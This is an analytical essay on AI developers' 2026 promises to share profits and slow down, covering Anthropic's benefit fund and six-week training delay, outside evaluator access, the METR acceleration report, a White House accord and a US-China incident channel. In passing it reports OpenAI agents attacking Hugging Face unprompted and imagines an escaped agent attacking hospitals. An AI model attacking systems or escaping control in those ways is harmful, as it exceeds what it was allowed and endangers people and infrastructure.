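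For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. If the rises compound, a tenfold increase would allow five additions, bringing the fund to 15%. Under OpenAI's old cap, the public share would have approached 100% as profits grew.

Anthropic's promise is also much easier to escape. The additions are at the board's discretion, and the fund would be a company that Anthropic owns. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that shareholders still had to approve the plan, and that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline or the fund's governance. Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public.

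No leading AI developer appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause, or any other binding promise to share windfall profits, since OpenAI abolished its cap. The OpenAI nonprofit's right to extra shares is the nearest equivalent.

### From a pledge to pause to a call to slow down

Promises to hold back have a similar history. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. Its February 2026 revision of that policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

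That argument has some merit. In Tan's race model, a party that holds back alone only lets its rival take the same risk. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, before pausing looked likely to hurt it much.

In July, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the ability to slow AI development. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that support was concentrated among prominent employees, and distinguishes building the ability to slow down from using it immediately. Developers still need these people, so they have some leverage, but signing a letter uses very little of it compared with refusing to work on the next model.

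Anthropic's chief executive took up the phrase in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said two things had convinced him that progress had to slow. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
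2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei thought some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

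Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, but their replies were friendlier than the race models would suggest. Altman said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

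Musk's version could concentrate power further. If a developer withholds a model from the public but uses it for its own research, outsiders lose access while the developer keeps advancing. The slowdown Amodei described would have to cover research inside the companies, which is harder for outsiders to observe than public releases.

Governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. It had some reason for suspicion, since Amodei also supported tighter restrictions on chip sales to China.

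In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the industry shouldn't set its own pace, and that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If everyone slows equally, the leader stays in front, so support from companies that are behind is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than support from the leader. OpenAI was close behind Anthropic at the time, so Altman's support is some evidence of that willingness, but he promised to admit evaluators without agreeing to any limit on speed.

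### What the evaluators can see

By early December, both companies had begun to let evaluators in. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi calls the original pledge excellent but says neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have valuable secrets to protect. *AI #197* describes OpenAI as allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators". No law requires either company to fulfill the rest of the pledge.

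An earlier METR project gives some idea of what access can achieve. Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The result was embarrassing for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, and METR published it two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

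But Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that explaining what caused the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Rivals deciding whether to slow down need this kind of information about each other, but each would rather hide its own.

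METR's finding shows how much a slowdown would have to achieve. If Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks and then continued at its new speed, it would still do as much in a year as it used to do in about 92 weeks. The finding doesn't show that Anthropic broke its word, because most of the year it covered came before Amodei's essay.

OpenAI has suggested another way to check progress. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November the company published its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and asked other developers to do the same. Developers could use such a measure to agree on a pace, but it covers only the first stage of training, so a company could keep to a limit on perplexity while improving its models quickly in later stages.

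### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial" and said more than 100 employees had moved to safety work. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was using the extra time to better protect its model weights, and that Amodei said no particular security or safety problem had caused the delay.

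The leading model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could lose its place because of the six-week delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will be able to see when training starts. Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, before presenting it as leadership on safety. It also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

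The prospectus makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7% but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is only weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost Anthropic nothing.

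Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. If each new model makes research 25% faster than its predecessor did, researchers who use the old model for those 14 days lose only about 3 days of progress. Amodei wants Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days for every leading developer, and a 90-day wait would lose them 18 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, those losses would be 7 and 45 days. The rule would sensibly slow developers most when AI was accelerating research most, but this also means that a company might willingly follow it now and look for exceptions later. Anthropic already exempts safety research and decides for itself which work qualifies.

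### Laws that developers ask for

Amodei also proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and government authority to block unsafe models. Shared rules would remove the disadvantage of holding back alone. But he rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Critics compared these proposals with what Anthropic had asked for privately. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says the only federal bill the company has supported is an October draft that would override some state laws and make it hard for the government to block a model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Bullock's prediction that Anthropic will oppose strong safety laws in practice. Critics can test this against the promise in Amodei's essay to make such laws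 one of his main priorities and to let states go further. Endorsing a specific bill that could delay Anthropic's own products would be much stronger evidence of that commitment than another essay.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would go further, banning superintelligence permanently and pausing advanced AI development until there are federal rules. Congress has not passed it, so a developer that broke its promise to slow down would face no penalty under either proposal.

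### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, create an internal team to check this monitoring, work with an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of this work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

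The accord does not limit speed or mention sharing the benefits of AI. It also does not create a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it finds agreeable.

On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. The accord hadn't lapsed, but the first deadlines were still weeks away. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February.

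### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel to warn each other about incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", while China still calls it AI. Both governments planned another exchange in or by November.

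The White House didn't say when the channel would start or which incidents each side would have to report, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue as established and the channel as still being set up in November. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

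A warning channel mainly requires the United States and China to solve a coordination problem. If an AI agent escapes and starts attacking Chinese hospitals, both governments benefit from Beijing knowing that it wasn't a deliberate American attack, and neither has to give up any power. But in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Reporting what an escaped system did could reveal its capabilities.

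Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, suggested that these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. According to Forethought's calculations, both sides have the most to gain from a prize-sharing deal in roughly this situation, but the two governments have announced no negotiations on one.

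### What other countries have actually received

Most countries have no realistic chance of winning the AI race, so they depend on what its leaders decide to share. The largest benefits they have received came mostly from developers' free releases, outside any treaty. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold database offers predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries have used it. These countries have probably benefited even more from open-weight models.

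Both forms of sharing have limits. A country can download a model but still needs chips to run it, and most countries have few. Companies also give models away for commercial and political reasons. A Chinese developer that releases its weights to win customers from OpenAI may stop once it has won them.

Deliberate international programmes are tiny by comparison. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million in funding and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and surrounding communities by 2028. UN member states agreed in 2024 to consider a global fund to help poorer countries use AI. In February 2026 the secretary-general was still asking for $3 billion to start it, less than 0.25% of Anthropic's value in November 2026.

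Through the three routes that Clare and colleagues describe, countries have received a lot of access, few resources and apparently no agreed share of AI companies' profits. No international arrangement gives them a vote on what the leading developers build.

### Learning to cooperate, or agreeing to what is cheap

On a hopeful reading, rivals are learning to coordinate because the danger has become obvious. In July employees were asking for the option to slow down. By December two leading companies had let in some outside evaluators, one had delayed a major training run, and the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk. Cooperation between rivals often begins with small promises that each side can check. Anthropic and OpenAI might each sincerely be willing to slow down, but only if the other did, and keep racing because neither could tell whether the other had slowed. Evaluators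 they both trusted could solve this problem by confirming that both had started to slow.

On the other reading, the companies agree only to what requires little sacrifice. OpenAI's cap and Anthropic's pledge to pause were the two promises that would have required the most in an extreme situation. The companies removed both by rewriting them before either had any effect, so neither company had to break its promise. Since then, they have offered mostly monitoring, short delays and shares in a company that is already extremely valuable.

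The second reading fits the record on sharing better, although two abandoned promises are a small sample. The evidence on restraint is more mixed. Six weeks could be enough for Anthropic to lose its lead, and a purely cynical company would have had little reason to let METR publish its findings just before a share sale. But no developer has yet agreed with a rival to train more slowly, and only a few months have passed since Amodei's essay.

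Even if the hopeful reading is right about restraint, a slower race could still end with one winner. The slower pace would give other people more time to secure a share or a vote, but rivals did not promise them either one in any of their 2026 agreements.
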